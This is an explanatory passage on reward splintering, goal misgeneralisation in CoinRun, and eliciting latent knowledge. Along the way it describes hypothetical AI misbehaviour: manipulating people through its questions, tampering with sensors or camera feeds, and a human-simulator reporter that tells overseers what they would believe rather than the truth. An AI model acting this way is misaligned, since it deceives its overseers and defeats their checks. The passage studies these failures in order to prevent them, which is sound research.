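The post then measures how badly the readings conflict. Let m(r) be the highest score on r that the agent can expect if it pursues r alone. The measure is

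Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term is the weighted sum of the highest rewards possible if a separate agent optimized for each reading. The second is the highest reward one agent can get from the weighted mixture. Suppose *red* and *smooth* both have weight 0.5, and the agent can make one object. If it can make an ordinary rube, it satisfies both readings and the measure is 1 − 1 = 0. If its materials allow only a furred red object or a smooth blue one, it can satisfy only one reading, and the measure is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Readings can therefore differ on many objects without raising the measure, as long as one course of action is best for all of them.

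The same post describes an AI that talks to people, who then click a button to report whether they are happy with the conversation. The AI notices that people who click "happy" also smile. Its reward now has two readings, but it can still pursue both at once. They conflict only when the AI learns that some people smile and leave before clicking, and that some bored people click at random. Two readings can also diverge when the AI gains power. If it learned to enforce fixed laws and later becomes able to change them, it cannot determine from its training whether making the law easier to enforce counts as success.

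### Tracing a goal back to its training

Suppose that in training every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, but that colour and shape are independent in the wider world. An AI that can see only colour learns to count red objects. When it moves into the wider world, it still counts red objects because it has no other feature to use. When it later becomes able to see shape, it has no reason to consider shape, because it already has a goal about colour in a world where colour and shape are independent.

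Each step had only one natural refactoring. But if we compare the AI's first model directly with its last, "count cubes" fits the training data as well as "count red objects" does. If the AI had learned to see shape before it left training, it would have had both readings and found that they give different results in the wider world. So natural refactoring is not transitive, because a chain of natural steps can lead to a goal that is just one of several natural readings of the original. The order in which an agent learns things can decide which goal it ends up with.

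Armstrong concludes that an AI should compare each new model with a model of its training environment, not with its latest translation of the goal. This also matters for de Blanc's method, because an agent that translates its goal, discards the original and later translates the translation may become confident in one reading without having considered the others.

To follow this advice, the AI has to keep its training data and search them again whenever it gains a new feature. *Reward splintering for AI design* has the AI do this when it discovers smiles. The search works only if the old data contain the new feature. If the factory stored only each object's colour, nobody can find out later what shape the objects were.

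### What to do when the readings disagree

An AI can check for splintering to detect that its situation differs from training. Suppose the AI learns to detect metals and finds that every rube in training contained palladium, but that many rubes outside it contain vanadium. The reward has splintered along a feature that neither the AI nor its supervisor knew about during training. Armstrong would use the same check against self-delusion. An AI could represent both an object's real colour and the colour its detector reports. The two always agreed in training, so the reward could refer to either, and the AI should notice this ambiguity before it tampers with the detector.

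The AI can then ask people a question, such as whether a furred rube counts. It should choose the question that best separates rewards that fit well but are hard to satisfy together. This helps only if people have an answer. In his slides for a talk, *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. Asking this person to choose between Croatia and Yugoslavia might not have revealed an existing preference.

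Asking also becomes less useful as the AI gets better at predicting people. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers an AI that knows which reward its supervisors would settle on after each question it could ask. By choosing the question, it chooses its own goal and gets people to approve it. The post suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but accepts that a capable enough AI could get any answer with questions that pass as honest. That AI would then have to extend its goal by its own judgement, with some extra caution.

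The other main response is caution. An earlier proposal, inverse reward design, treats the training reward as evidence about the true reward and maximises the worst case over the rewards that fit. If the readings are *red*, *smooth* and *cube*, an ordinary rube scores 1 in the worst case and a furred rube scores 0, so the AI sticks to ordinary rubes. Armstrong wants the AI to become more cautious the more its reward splinters. He thinks other designs for cautious agents give too little guidance on how cautious to be.

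The worst case depends on which readings the AI includes. For any new object, some reward fits all the training data and assigns that object a value of minus a million. An AI that took the minimum over every refactoring would never make anything new, not even an ordinary rube. A conservative AI therefore needs a way to exclude unnatural readings, just as the definition of splintering does.

Armstrong's last suggestion is to preserve the background features of the training environment. An AI that learns to tell happy people from sad people has no reason to value the fact that they are people, since this was true of both groups. It might replace them with smiling robots. Armstrong's remedy is to penalise environments that would have been improbable in training. If R_τ is the training reward, he proposes

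(max R_τ − R_τ) · log Q(e).

This formula does not do what he wants, because its first factor is zero whenever the reward reaches its maximum, which removes the penalty. Suppose R_τ runs from 0 to 1, happy people have probability 0.1 and smiling robots have probability one in a billion. If both earn the full reward, both score 0, the highest possible score. Adding a penalty directly, as in R_τ + α log Q(e), works better. With natural logarithms and α = 0.1, happy people score 0.77 and the robots score −1.07.

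Armstrong says that even a working penalty would be too strict. It would count against every date after training, since none of them occurred in training, and against people unlike those in the training data. He suggests adding examples, such as robots labelled as failures, and listing features that may change freely. Someone has to write that list, because the data can't supply it. If an AI learns to drive from a taxi firm whose cars were all yellow and whose passengers all survived, nothing in its data makes survival more important than yellow paint.

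### Generalised models and imperfect links

In 2021 Armstrong recast the formalism as a category, a mathematical structure made up of objects and morphisms, which are arrows that lead from one object to another and can be chained together. In *Generalised models as a category* he writes that he is "not fully sold" on category theory but that it forces careful thinking. The objects are models, which he now calls generalised models. A morphism is a relation r that links environments of one model with environments of another. An environment may have several links or none.

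The links must be consistent with the probabilities in both models. For any set of environments E₀ in the first model, let r(E₀) be the set of environments in the second model linked to at least one member of E₀. The second model must give r(E₀) at least as much probability as the first gives E₀, and the same must hold in the other direction. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links. When the condition holds, he can construct an underlying model with the features of both, so the two models are consistent views of one reality.

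Successive theories rarely meet this condition. Relativity and Newtonian mechanics give slightly different predictions even at low speeds, and the ideal gas law only approximates a model of bouncing atoms. In *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, Armstrong (2021) therefore requires only that every possible environment in either model be linked to at least one possible environment in the other. He then defines L(r) as the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make r exact. An underlying model still exists, and it can place all of the error in the old model, all of it in the new one, or some in each.

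Suppose the old model gives a hidden coin a 0.7 probability of showing heads, and the new model gives it 0.6. If r links heads with heads, L(r) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it links heads with tails, L(r) = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so L distinguishes the intended correspondence from the spurious one. If both models treat the coin as fair, L is zero for both relations and, like de Blanc's cost, cannot distinguish them.

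Armstrong proposes L as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. He points out that a low value may mean only that the situations where the two models differ are unlikely. This is a serious weakness for an agent with a goal. A furred rube that turns up once in a billion years adds almost nothing to L, but an AI that can easily make furred rubes may fill the factory with them.

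### Has the model changed, or only the world?

A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that Armstrong had merged two different problems. A classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs will probably misclassify a white cat, because it learned to distinguish them by colour. Its features and probabilities are still the same, and only the world has changed, whereas in an ontological crisis the system changes itself. The commenter added that in most machine learning systems, from AIXI to most deep neural networks, the set of features never changes.

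Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since ideas for handling one problem may apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because designers can guard against unfamiliar surroundings by controlling the environment, and against a change of model by restricting what the system may learn. The commenter preferred to define rewards only over sensor readings and motor commands, which every later model would keep. This prevents splintering, but it brings back the drawbacks of sensor goals.

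In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong was asked whether visiting an unfamiliar place differs from learning new physics. He said, "All of these are on a continuum." His definition of refinement supports this, since it includes the case where the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows.

The commenter is right that this describes the classifier from outside. The classifier has no list of environments to extend, so it won't detect the change unless its designers build in a way to compare readings. But the ambiguity is the same whether a white cat or a new theory of cats reveals it, because "cat" and "black animal" fit the training pictures equally well. This is why researchers could later test Armstrong's ideas on CoinRun, a video game that involves no new physics.

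### Which links should count?

A category theorist who examined the formalism in 2022 thought the objects of the category were well chosen, because Q records what a model predicts, not the form of its equations. The theorist found the morphisms weaker. They are relations, which either link two environments or don't, whereas the connections inside each model are probabilistic. The same relation can therefore fit several underlying models, and Armstrong's construction gives no way to choose among them.

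The imperfect morphisms made this worse. When two models contradict each other, it is unclear what a link between their environments means. Armstrong had listed several conditions that a relation might satisfy. Ordinary learning from evidence rules out some environments and keeps the rest, but it satisfies none of these conditions unless one reverses the arrow. The examiner thought that a suitable class of morphisms should exist and was certain that nobody had identified it yet. Until someone does, researchers can prove little about splintering with category theory.

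Armstrong had conceded much of this in his slides, which list features and improvements to Q as poorly integrated into the formalism. The criticism doesn't undermine the theory of refinement and splintering, which doesn't depend on the category. But a general account of how one model may relate to the next is missing, and without it nobody can prove that a procedure for updating models is safe for the goal.

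The examiner suggested replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models, which would have to match each model's own probabilities when the other model is ignored. This would remove the mismatch between yes-or-no links and probabilities, although the examiner warned that it may not work for models whose probabilities are only partly defined. The matching requirement still would not determine which features correspond. If each model contains a fair coin, for example, the joint distribution could always pair heads with heads, always pair heads with tails, or treat the coins as independent, and the coin in each model would be fair in all three cases.

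## Concept extrapolation tested on CoinRun

When a goal splits into conflicting interpretations, the agent still has to act. Armstrong calls the next step concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned in one setting to settings where the features that usually occur together no longer do. The agent generates candidate interpretations of its goal, then chooses one or looks for behaviour that does well on several. In 2023 Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, tested this on CoinRun, a video game in which agents trained to collect a coin tend to learn to run to the right instead.

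### One successor, several or none

In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that some concepts have a single clear successor after a change of theory, while others have several or none. Energy after relativity is not quite the same concept as energy before it, but no other concept was a serious candidate to succeed the old one. Temperature has at least two successors: the physicist's definition, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the sensation of hot and cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond has survived.

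A unique successor is easiest to get when the old concepts were approximations of a simpler, exact concept all along, as was mostly the case in physics. Armstrong doubts that human values are like this, because he doesn't think a single well-defined utility function underlies them. His example of a successful extrapolation is legal equality. People have many conflicting feelings about fairness, and societies distilled some of them into a new rule. If they started again, they might arrive at a different one. For a goal like this, the intended correspondence may not exist until someone has done the extrapolation.

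Armstrong therefore thinks that no theory guarantees success or failure, and that people will have to find out by experiment. His first experiments used pictures of digits. Suppose an AI learns to tell a 0 above another 0 from a 1 above another 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any single curve in either digit is also enough to sort the pictures. If the AI later sees many pictures of a 0 above a 1, it should separate top from bottom. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should separate left from right. The AI can therefore use new, unlabelled pictures to work out which features to separate.

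### Two goals that earn the same reward

CoinRun is a simple platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past lava and monsters, which end the level if it touches them. It earns a reward of 1 for collecting the level's only coin and nothing for anything else.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the right-hand wall. The agents still played well but pursued the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. This differs from a loss of skill, such as blundering when the screen's contrast changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain goal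 misgeneralisation.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) aimed to correct the goal without giving the agent any reward in the new levels. They trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end, then compared it with an agent that used Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

The ACE agent also began in the training levels, where it collected examples of situations that did and did not earn a reward. Each example consisted of the last two images and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action. The examples used two images because the agent's character has momentum. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mostly to the right and saved images from the first 50 time steps, without learning whether its actions would have earned a reward.

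ACE compared these images with the training examples and produced two possible reward functions, R₀ and R₁. R₀ turned out to reward going right, and R₁ getting the coin. A person could look at one high-scoring image for each and pick the one that showed success, which provided a single bit of information. With R₁ selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward. A "prudent" version needed no human choice and maximised the average of R₀ and R₁.

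### Reading the scores

Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent, average of R₀ and R₁ | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's score of 59% does not show that it is trying to get the coin, because the coin often lies on the way to the right and an agent can collect it by accident. The baseline agent ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, yet it gets the coin in more than half the levels. The standard agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline in their experiment, so their scores are not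 comparable with these.

The baseline also affects how large the improvement looks. Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE's result as more than a fourfold improvement on the standard agent, since 16.20 is about 4.5 times 3.63. Without subtracting the baseline, the ACE agent got the coin about 1.2 times as often. The 12.57 percentage point gap between the agents is probably the best measure, because both had learned to avoid obstacles and the baseline had not.

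The agents' behavior in two levels is better evidence of a changed goal than their percentage scores, which can't prove on their own what an agent is pursuing. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin on their way to the right-hand wall. The standard agent stayed at the wall, jumping up and down, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. In the other, the coin lay just in front of some monsters. The standard agent stayed on the left, while the ACE agent went straight to the coin.

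The comparison doesn't control for the ACE agent's 100,000 extra time steps of practice on the new levels, which the standard agent didn't get. Training another agent on R₀ for the same time would have shown how much the practice helped, although practice at going right would hardly teach an agent to turn back. The ACE agent also missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the scores don't separate levels where it died from levels where it went the wrong way.

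The prudent agent is the only one that improved without anyone telling it which reading was right. But averaging the two rewards makes it only weakly cautious, because it still earns half the maximum if it reaches the wall without the coin. If it maximised the lower of the two rewards instead, it would earn nothing until it had both reached the wall and collected the coin.

### How to train classifiers that disagree

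ACE was proprietary in 2023, and the CoinRun paper does not explain how it found its two reward functions. Published methods of the same general kind, called diversification methods, show how this can be done. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced one called DivDis. Its example is a network trained to tell cows from camels when every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that learned the animal and one that learned the background would both get every training picture right.

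DivDis gives one network several outputs, called heads, and trains every head to label the training pictures correctly. It also shows them unlabelled pictures from the new setting, where animal and background sometimes come apart, and penalises heads whose answers there depend on each other. The measure of dependence between heads i and j is their mutual information,

I(i, j) = D( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) ).

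Here ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ are the two heads' answers, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that de Blanc used for his corridors. The formula compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent.

Suppose the new pictures show cows and camels on grass and sand, with all four combinations equally common. Two heads that both recognise the animal always agree, so their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If one recognises the animal and the other the background, every pair of answers is equally common and the mutual information is zero. Training reduces mutual information, so it favours heads that recognise different features.

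Just rewarding the heads for disagreeing would let one head give the opposite of the other's answer on every new picture while using the same feature. Mutual information penalises this as heavily as full agreement. A further term keeps each head from giving the same answer to every new picture.

Someone then has to choose a head. DivDis finds the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them. In the example above, one labelled picture of a cow on sand would be enough to choose. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though in some experiments a single label was enough. They also showed that a person can sometimes choose without new labels, by looking at which part of a training image each head relies on.

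DivDis was tested on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, after every training photograph in which the background didn't match the bird had been removed. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it was right 82.4% of the time. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way were right only 34.8% of the time, because both tended to learn the same easy feature.

Aligned AI tried a similar test on faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one. A coloured bar is much easier for a network to learn than an expression, but ACE separated the two. The formula in *Reward splintering for AI design* would probably favour the bar, since both readings fit the labels and the bar is simpler. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described a version with the word "happy" or "sad" written on each picture. An AI that became able to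 edit the text could satisfy the wrong reading by writing "happy" on pictures of people who were not smiling.

### How often the features come apart

DivDis works best when the two features are independent in the new pictures. If animal and background disagree in only 10% of them, the correct pair of heads has a mutual information of about 0.37, and training may replace it with a less sensible pair with lower mutual information. Another method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree*, trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on the new data, so it works best when the features disagree on every new picture. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that accuracy could fall by as much as 30 percentage points when the new data didn't suit the method.

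Aligned AI has since published a version of ACE that tries to avoid this, in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a lower bound on how often the features indicate different classes. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabelled pictures, two classifiers and a bound of 10%. The method finds the 50 pictures that the first classifier is most likely to call a camel and the second a cow, and the 50 most likely to get the opposite answers. It then trains the classifiers to give those answers with more confidence. This step leaves out the other 900 pictures, so the classifiers can still agree on them.

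Across six image and text datasets, ACE with a bound of 10% beat DivDis and D-BAT when the features disagreed in 10% of the new examples. With a bound of 50%, it beat them when the features disagreed in at least half of the examples, but did poorly at lower rates. A user who doesn't know the rate can try several bounds and look for the point where held-out loss gets worse. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for finding this point is somewhat ad hoc.

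The published method works on image and text classifiers, so it doesn't show exactly what ACE did in the game. It does show that the information for telling two readings apart comes from the unlabelled data. If the unlabelled pictures contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, training for disagreement could not reveal that "cow" and "grass" were different readings. In CoinRun, the 50 new levels provided this information by showing coins away from the right-hand end. Studying the structure of the original levels more closely could not have replaced them, because the two goals agreed in every one.

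### Getting the right candidate

New data can show that two readings of a goal differ, but a person still had to say which one the designers meant. A commenter on the CoinRun result thought a more capable AI would need less help, because any AI able to do science would notice that two goals fit its evidence and would run an experiment to tell them apart. The commenter seems right that such an AI would notice. But the new levels gave no reward, so trying each goal would not have taught the agent which one was meant, and it would have had to ask someone. An agent that had already settled on moving right as its goal would have had no reason to ask.

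Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems and wants later ones to choose the right reading themselves. In the AXRP interview, he said that one of the bigger challenges is getting that reading onto the list at all. If an AI is already choosing between happy people and videos of happy people, he considers most of the problem solved. He believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good world model would find "actual happy people" fairly easily, since it fits the training videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do.

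Listing the possible readings was easy in CoinRun because its designers had built in a single confound, so two readings were enough. But a coin also has a shape and a colour, and "touch the yellow thing" fits the original levels as well as "get the coin" does. If nothing else in the new levels is yellow, moving the coin won't separate these two readings either. The person might pick the picture of the coin and get an agent that chases yellow flowers in the next game.

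Adding more candidates doesn't guarantee a good one, even if they are diverse. Suppose there are two new pictures, both of cows. One classifier calls them cow and camel, another calls them camel and cow, and a third calls them both camels. These classifiers are diverse, since no two agree on more than one picture, but none gets more than half the answers right. Benoit and colleagues prove a result of this kind for larger sets. With eight pictures, there can be 15 classifiers that differ this much from one another, none of them better than a coin toss.

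Real networks do better because they don't try every possible way of labelling pictures. Their design and earlier training make some features easier to learn, and these are often features people care about, but not reliably. Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best network for a task with the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the best network for one task was not the best for another. Using up to five hypotheses instead of two did not close the gap. If the correct hypothesis is not among those generated, the person who makes the final choice can't add it.

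Someone who understands these preferences could at least predict which reading an agent will adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that, after giving each object a single score for that agent, Brown and Young could predict which object in a new pair the agent would reach more often about 90% of the time.

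Agents trained on one object and then another often kept a preference for features of the first, even when the second had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Armstrong had described a similar theoretical case, in which an AI's goal depended on whether it learned to see shape before or after leaving training. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Designers could use it to predict that an agent is likely to choose colour over shape, but they would still have to know which one they wanted.

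### Looking for the levels where the goals differ

If designers can reward the agent in a few levels where the goals require different behavior, they may not need a list of readings. Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. Such levels are hard to find in a larger environment when nobody knows in advance which wrong goal the agent will learn.

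In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use an adversary to look for levels where the intended goal and a proxy call for different behavior. In their example, a mouse in a maze should find cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, and the mouse earns 1 for finding it. A mouse that always goes to the corner still averages 0.99. Training that only requires an average within 0.01 of the best possible could stop with this mouse.

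The adversary chooses levels by regret instead. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the reward that a policy can expect and the maximum is over all policies π′. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 1 when it is somewhere else. An adversary looking for high regret will therefore keep moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also comes within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the same levels.

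In their experiments, ordinary training prevented the failure only once the goals differed in about 10% of levels in two of the three mazes, and about 1% in the third. The strongest adversary prevented it at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But this adversary relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated maze. If the goals didn't differ in any training level, an adversary could help only if it could create levels where they did.

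The proof also assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in the unusual levels, which the ACE agent in CoinRun didn't have. Minimax regret is therefore a good choice when designers can score any situation the adversary generates, but it doesn't determine what the score should be when the designers' own concept has splintered.

### When people cannot see the difference

A person could settle the CoinRun case because the coin was visible. The problem is harder when the thing that matters is hidden and the AI can tamper with the evidence. Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on two such tests, including "Diamond in a Vault". The training examples contained only untampered measurements, so the measurements looked good exactly when the outcome was good. In the new examples, some measurements looked good only because someone or something had tampered with them.

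ACE learned to tell real successes from fake ones without using the measurements in the new examples. On the diamond test, it came within one percentage point of the best existing method, which looks for evidence of tampering. On the other test, it beat the weaker existing methods but not the tampering-based one. The researchers knew that tampering happens only when the real outcome is bad, so when the two classifiers disagree, the one that outputs "bad" must be tracking the outcome. This knowledge of the test served as an anchor, so nobody had to choose between the classifiers by hand.

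*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what feedback can do without such knowledge. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Its developers see measurements of temperature, rain and wind, but not whether the sun was shining. They want the AI to report what it believes, but it could instead give whatever answer they would mark as correct. If their marks are right throughout training, both policies earn full reward, and the two give different answers only when the developers would make a mistake.

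According to the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that it produces the honest AI, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The theorem doesn't show that the other AI is more likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine how an AI reaches its answers, since two AIs that behave identically in training may still represent the world differently.

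## Lining up a human's world model with an AI's

Since feedback on an AI's answers can't guarantee honesty, researchers may have to study how the AI represents the world. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed doing this by finding which parts of the AI's world model correspond to which parts of a human's. Here the human's model is the old model, because people state their goals and questions in its terms, and the AI's model is the new one.

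Christiano wanted an alternative to training a network on questions and answers and trusting it to learn the simplest rule that fits. He compared matching two world models to interpretability research, which tries to find out what a network's neurons compute. Interpretability researchers can use many kinds of evidence besides simplicity, and he hoped the same would be true of matching world models.

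### A cat on camera

In Christiano's set-up, the human has a set of states S, each of which is a whole history of events. A probability distribution P gives how likely the human thinks each history is, and a function O: S → Ω gives the video a camera would record in that history. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′, but the set of possible videos Ω is the same for both.

The intended correspondence is a map c: S′ → S. To count the trees in a garden, the AI would work out in its own terms what is there, apply c and count the trees in the resulting state of the human's model. The map might have to group thousands of small parts into objects, or sort plants into categories that the AI doesn't use, so it could be very complicated.

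The rival map is

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

It uses the AI's model to predict the video, then works out what a human would believe after watching it.

Suppose the human thinks someone has tampered with 1% of camera feeds to make them show a cat in a room without one. The other 99% are accurate, and half of those rooms have a cat.

| History | Probability before the video | Probability after a cat video |
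|---|---|---|
| **Real cat** | 0.495 | 0.980 |
| **Empty room, honest camera** | 0.495 | 0 |
| **Empty room, fake cat on camera** | 0.010 | 0.020 |

A cat video has a total probability of 0.505, so a human who sees one assigns a probability of 0.495/0.505, or about 98%, to a real cat. If the AI's model represents the tampering clearly, the map c translates the AI's state as "fake cat", but c* still assigns 98% to a real cat because it discards everything that doesn't appear in the video.

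This makes c* a spurious correspondence, and the anchors that worked in de Blanc's corridor do not exclude it. The videos mean the same thing in both models, and every human state that c* selects would produce exactly the video the AI predicts.

Training on honest feeds barely separates the two maps. When the room contains a cat, c gives it 100% and c* gives it 98%, so both produce the answer "yes". If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, c* scores 0.02 lower than c on each cat video. If the trainers instead ask for the human's confidence, c* matches it exactly and c is overconfident. A single tampered feed with the correct label would lower c*'s score by 3.92, as much as 196 honest cat videos, but someone would have to know about the tampering to supply that label.

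A preference for simple maps may not help either. An AI that uses c* needs only the two world models, while an AI that uses c also needs c. Christiano noted a possible reply, that c and the AI's model together imply most of the human's model, so including c might save as much description as it adds. He still thought c* could well be simpler. People presumably arrive at their world models by looking for simple ones that predict well, so a search for simple models should find something similar, but nothing suggests that c would be as easy to find. He was not very confident in this argument and wanted to check it on concrete examples.

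The choice of map matters most when the AI acts. Suppose its goal is for a cat to be in the room. It can fetch a real cat, which works nine times in ten, or hack the camera, which always makes it show a cat. Under c, fetching scores 0.9 and hacking scores 0. Under c*, fetching scores 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88, and hacking scores 0.98. So c* turns a goal about the room back into a goal about sensor readings, which gives the AI the same incentive as Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

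### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, developed the problem with a different example. An AI runs the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out the plan whose footage looks best to people. Some plans may swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor has to represent the swap to get the footage right, so the researchers add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to give people the information the predictor has.

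Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that uses c a direct translator and one that uses c* a human simulator. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and converts its coordinates into "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the footage and the list of the vault's actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

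The report is written as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method produces a human simulator. The builder might start by getting better labels from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. If the camera software has a hundred flaws, the operator knows which one the plan exploited, while a viewer may never think of it.

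But a reporter could imitate a viewer patient enough to check all hundred. It would get every label right and still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor may produce knowledge faster than anyone can explain it. People could try to adopt the predictor's model as their own, but the word "diamond" might not refer to anything in that model, which is the problem the builder set out to solve.

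The builder can also penalise reporters for how they work inside. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only while the predictor is small enough. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model, but that model has a fixed size, while the translation grows with the predictor. If the human model takes a million bits to describe and each of the predictor's concepts takes a hundred bits to translate, the human simulator is simpler once the predictor has more than 10,000 concepts.

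A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so the direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to infer it from the footage. The penalty helps only if the training questions require enough reasoning to make simulation slow, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could build such a dataset.

They also considered penalising reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late, since it computes the footage last. Their counterexample is a careful robber who hacks the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the hack, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early can learn to answer "safe" at that point.

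### Turning the camera

Christiano had also looked for a test based on the relations between states. A room with a real cat is similar to rooms where the cat sits somewhere else, and a room with a hacked camera is similar to rooms where the hack is a little clumsier and the picture flickers. The map c keeps these similar states together, while c* sends the perfect hack to "real cat" and the clumsy one to "fake cat".

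To make this precise, he considered changes t that people can describe in ordinary language, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. Let f(t, s) be the result of making the change in a human state, and f′(t, s′) the result in an AI state. The correspondence should satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Translating and making the change should give the same result in either order. Mathematically, the translation c should commute with the change.

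Suppose the fake cat is a film on a screen in front of the camera, and turning the camera brings the edge of the screen into view. If we turn the camera in the AI's model and then apply c*, the video shows the edge and the human is certain that the cat is fake. If we apply c* first, we get a 98% chance of a real cat, and then turning the camera in the human's model leaves the chance at 98%, because it only shows a real cat from another angle. The two results disagree, whereas with c the cat is fake in either order. The test therefore exposes c* without anyone having to label the original video.

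Christiano could not make this work, because the test requires f′. "Turn the camera to the left" is a phrase from the human's model, and someone has to find the change in the AI's internal state that it stands for, which is already a question about how the two models correspond.

The easy way to learn f′ is to use c* itself, by imagining how the video would look after the turn and finding an AI state that produces that video. If the starting state contains the fake cat, this method can find a state in which the screen shows a film of the same cat from a new angle. Both routes then assign a 98% probability to a real cat, so c* passes the test.

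Sam Marks proposed a method that tried to avoid descriptions in ordinary language. He imagined a series of robberies in which a screen goes up in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each one after that. By the tenth, it goes up in 1/512 of a second, between two frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, but the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on sudden jumps would therefore count against the human simulator.

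The proposal won one of the prizes that the Alignment Research Center offered for ideas in early 2022. According to the Center's *ELK prize results*, it fails if small changes in the predictor's state can represent large changes in the world. For example, a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a small edit that reverses the meaning, and the direct translator would then make the biggest jumps.

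### Letting time pass

Nobody has to learn f′ when the change is the passing of time, because each model already has rules for what happens next. De Blanc relied on this to match his corridors. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers the same condition for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a fixed rule.

The AI's model is the grid itself. The human sees a new picture every hundred million steps. Each picture has 1,000 by 1,000 squares, and each square shows how many cells are alive in a region ten million cells wide. The human sorts what is there into still life (which never changes), soup (which churns unpredictably), and gliders (small shapes that travel diagonally).

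A map that sends every grid to the empty grid meets the condition perfectly, since an empty grid stays empty. Requiring the map to predict the right picture would exclude this case, as de Blanc's sensor terms do. Other cheats are harder to rule out. For example, the map could translate the whole grid into a computer somewhere in the human's world whose calculations match the real grid step by step. Similarly, a scrambled interpretation can make a neural network appear to follow a rule someone has chosen.

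The more serious case is a soup that regulates its own cell counts to look like still life. An adversary could use it to get through a wall that people believe is solid. The map c* translates the disguised soup as still life, and letting time pass doesn't expose the mistake, because still life stays still in the human's model and the next picture also shows something still. Both routes give the same result for as long as the disguise lasts.

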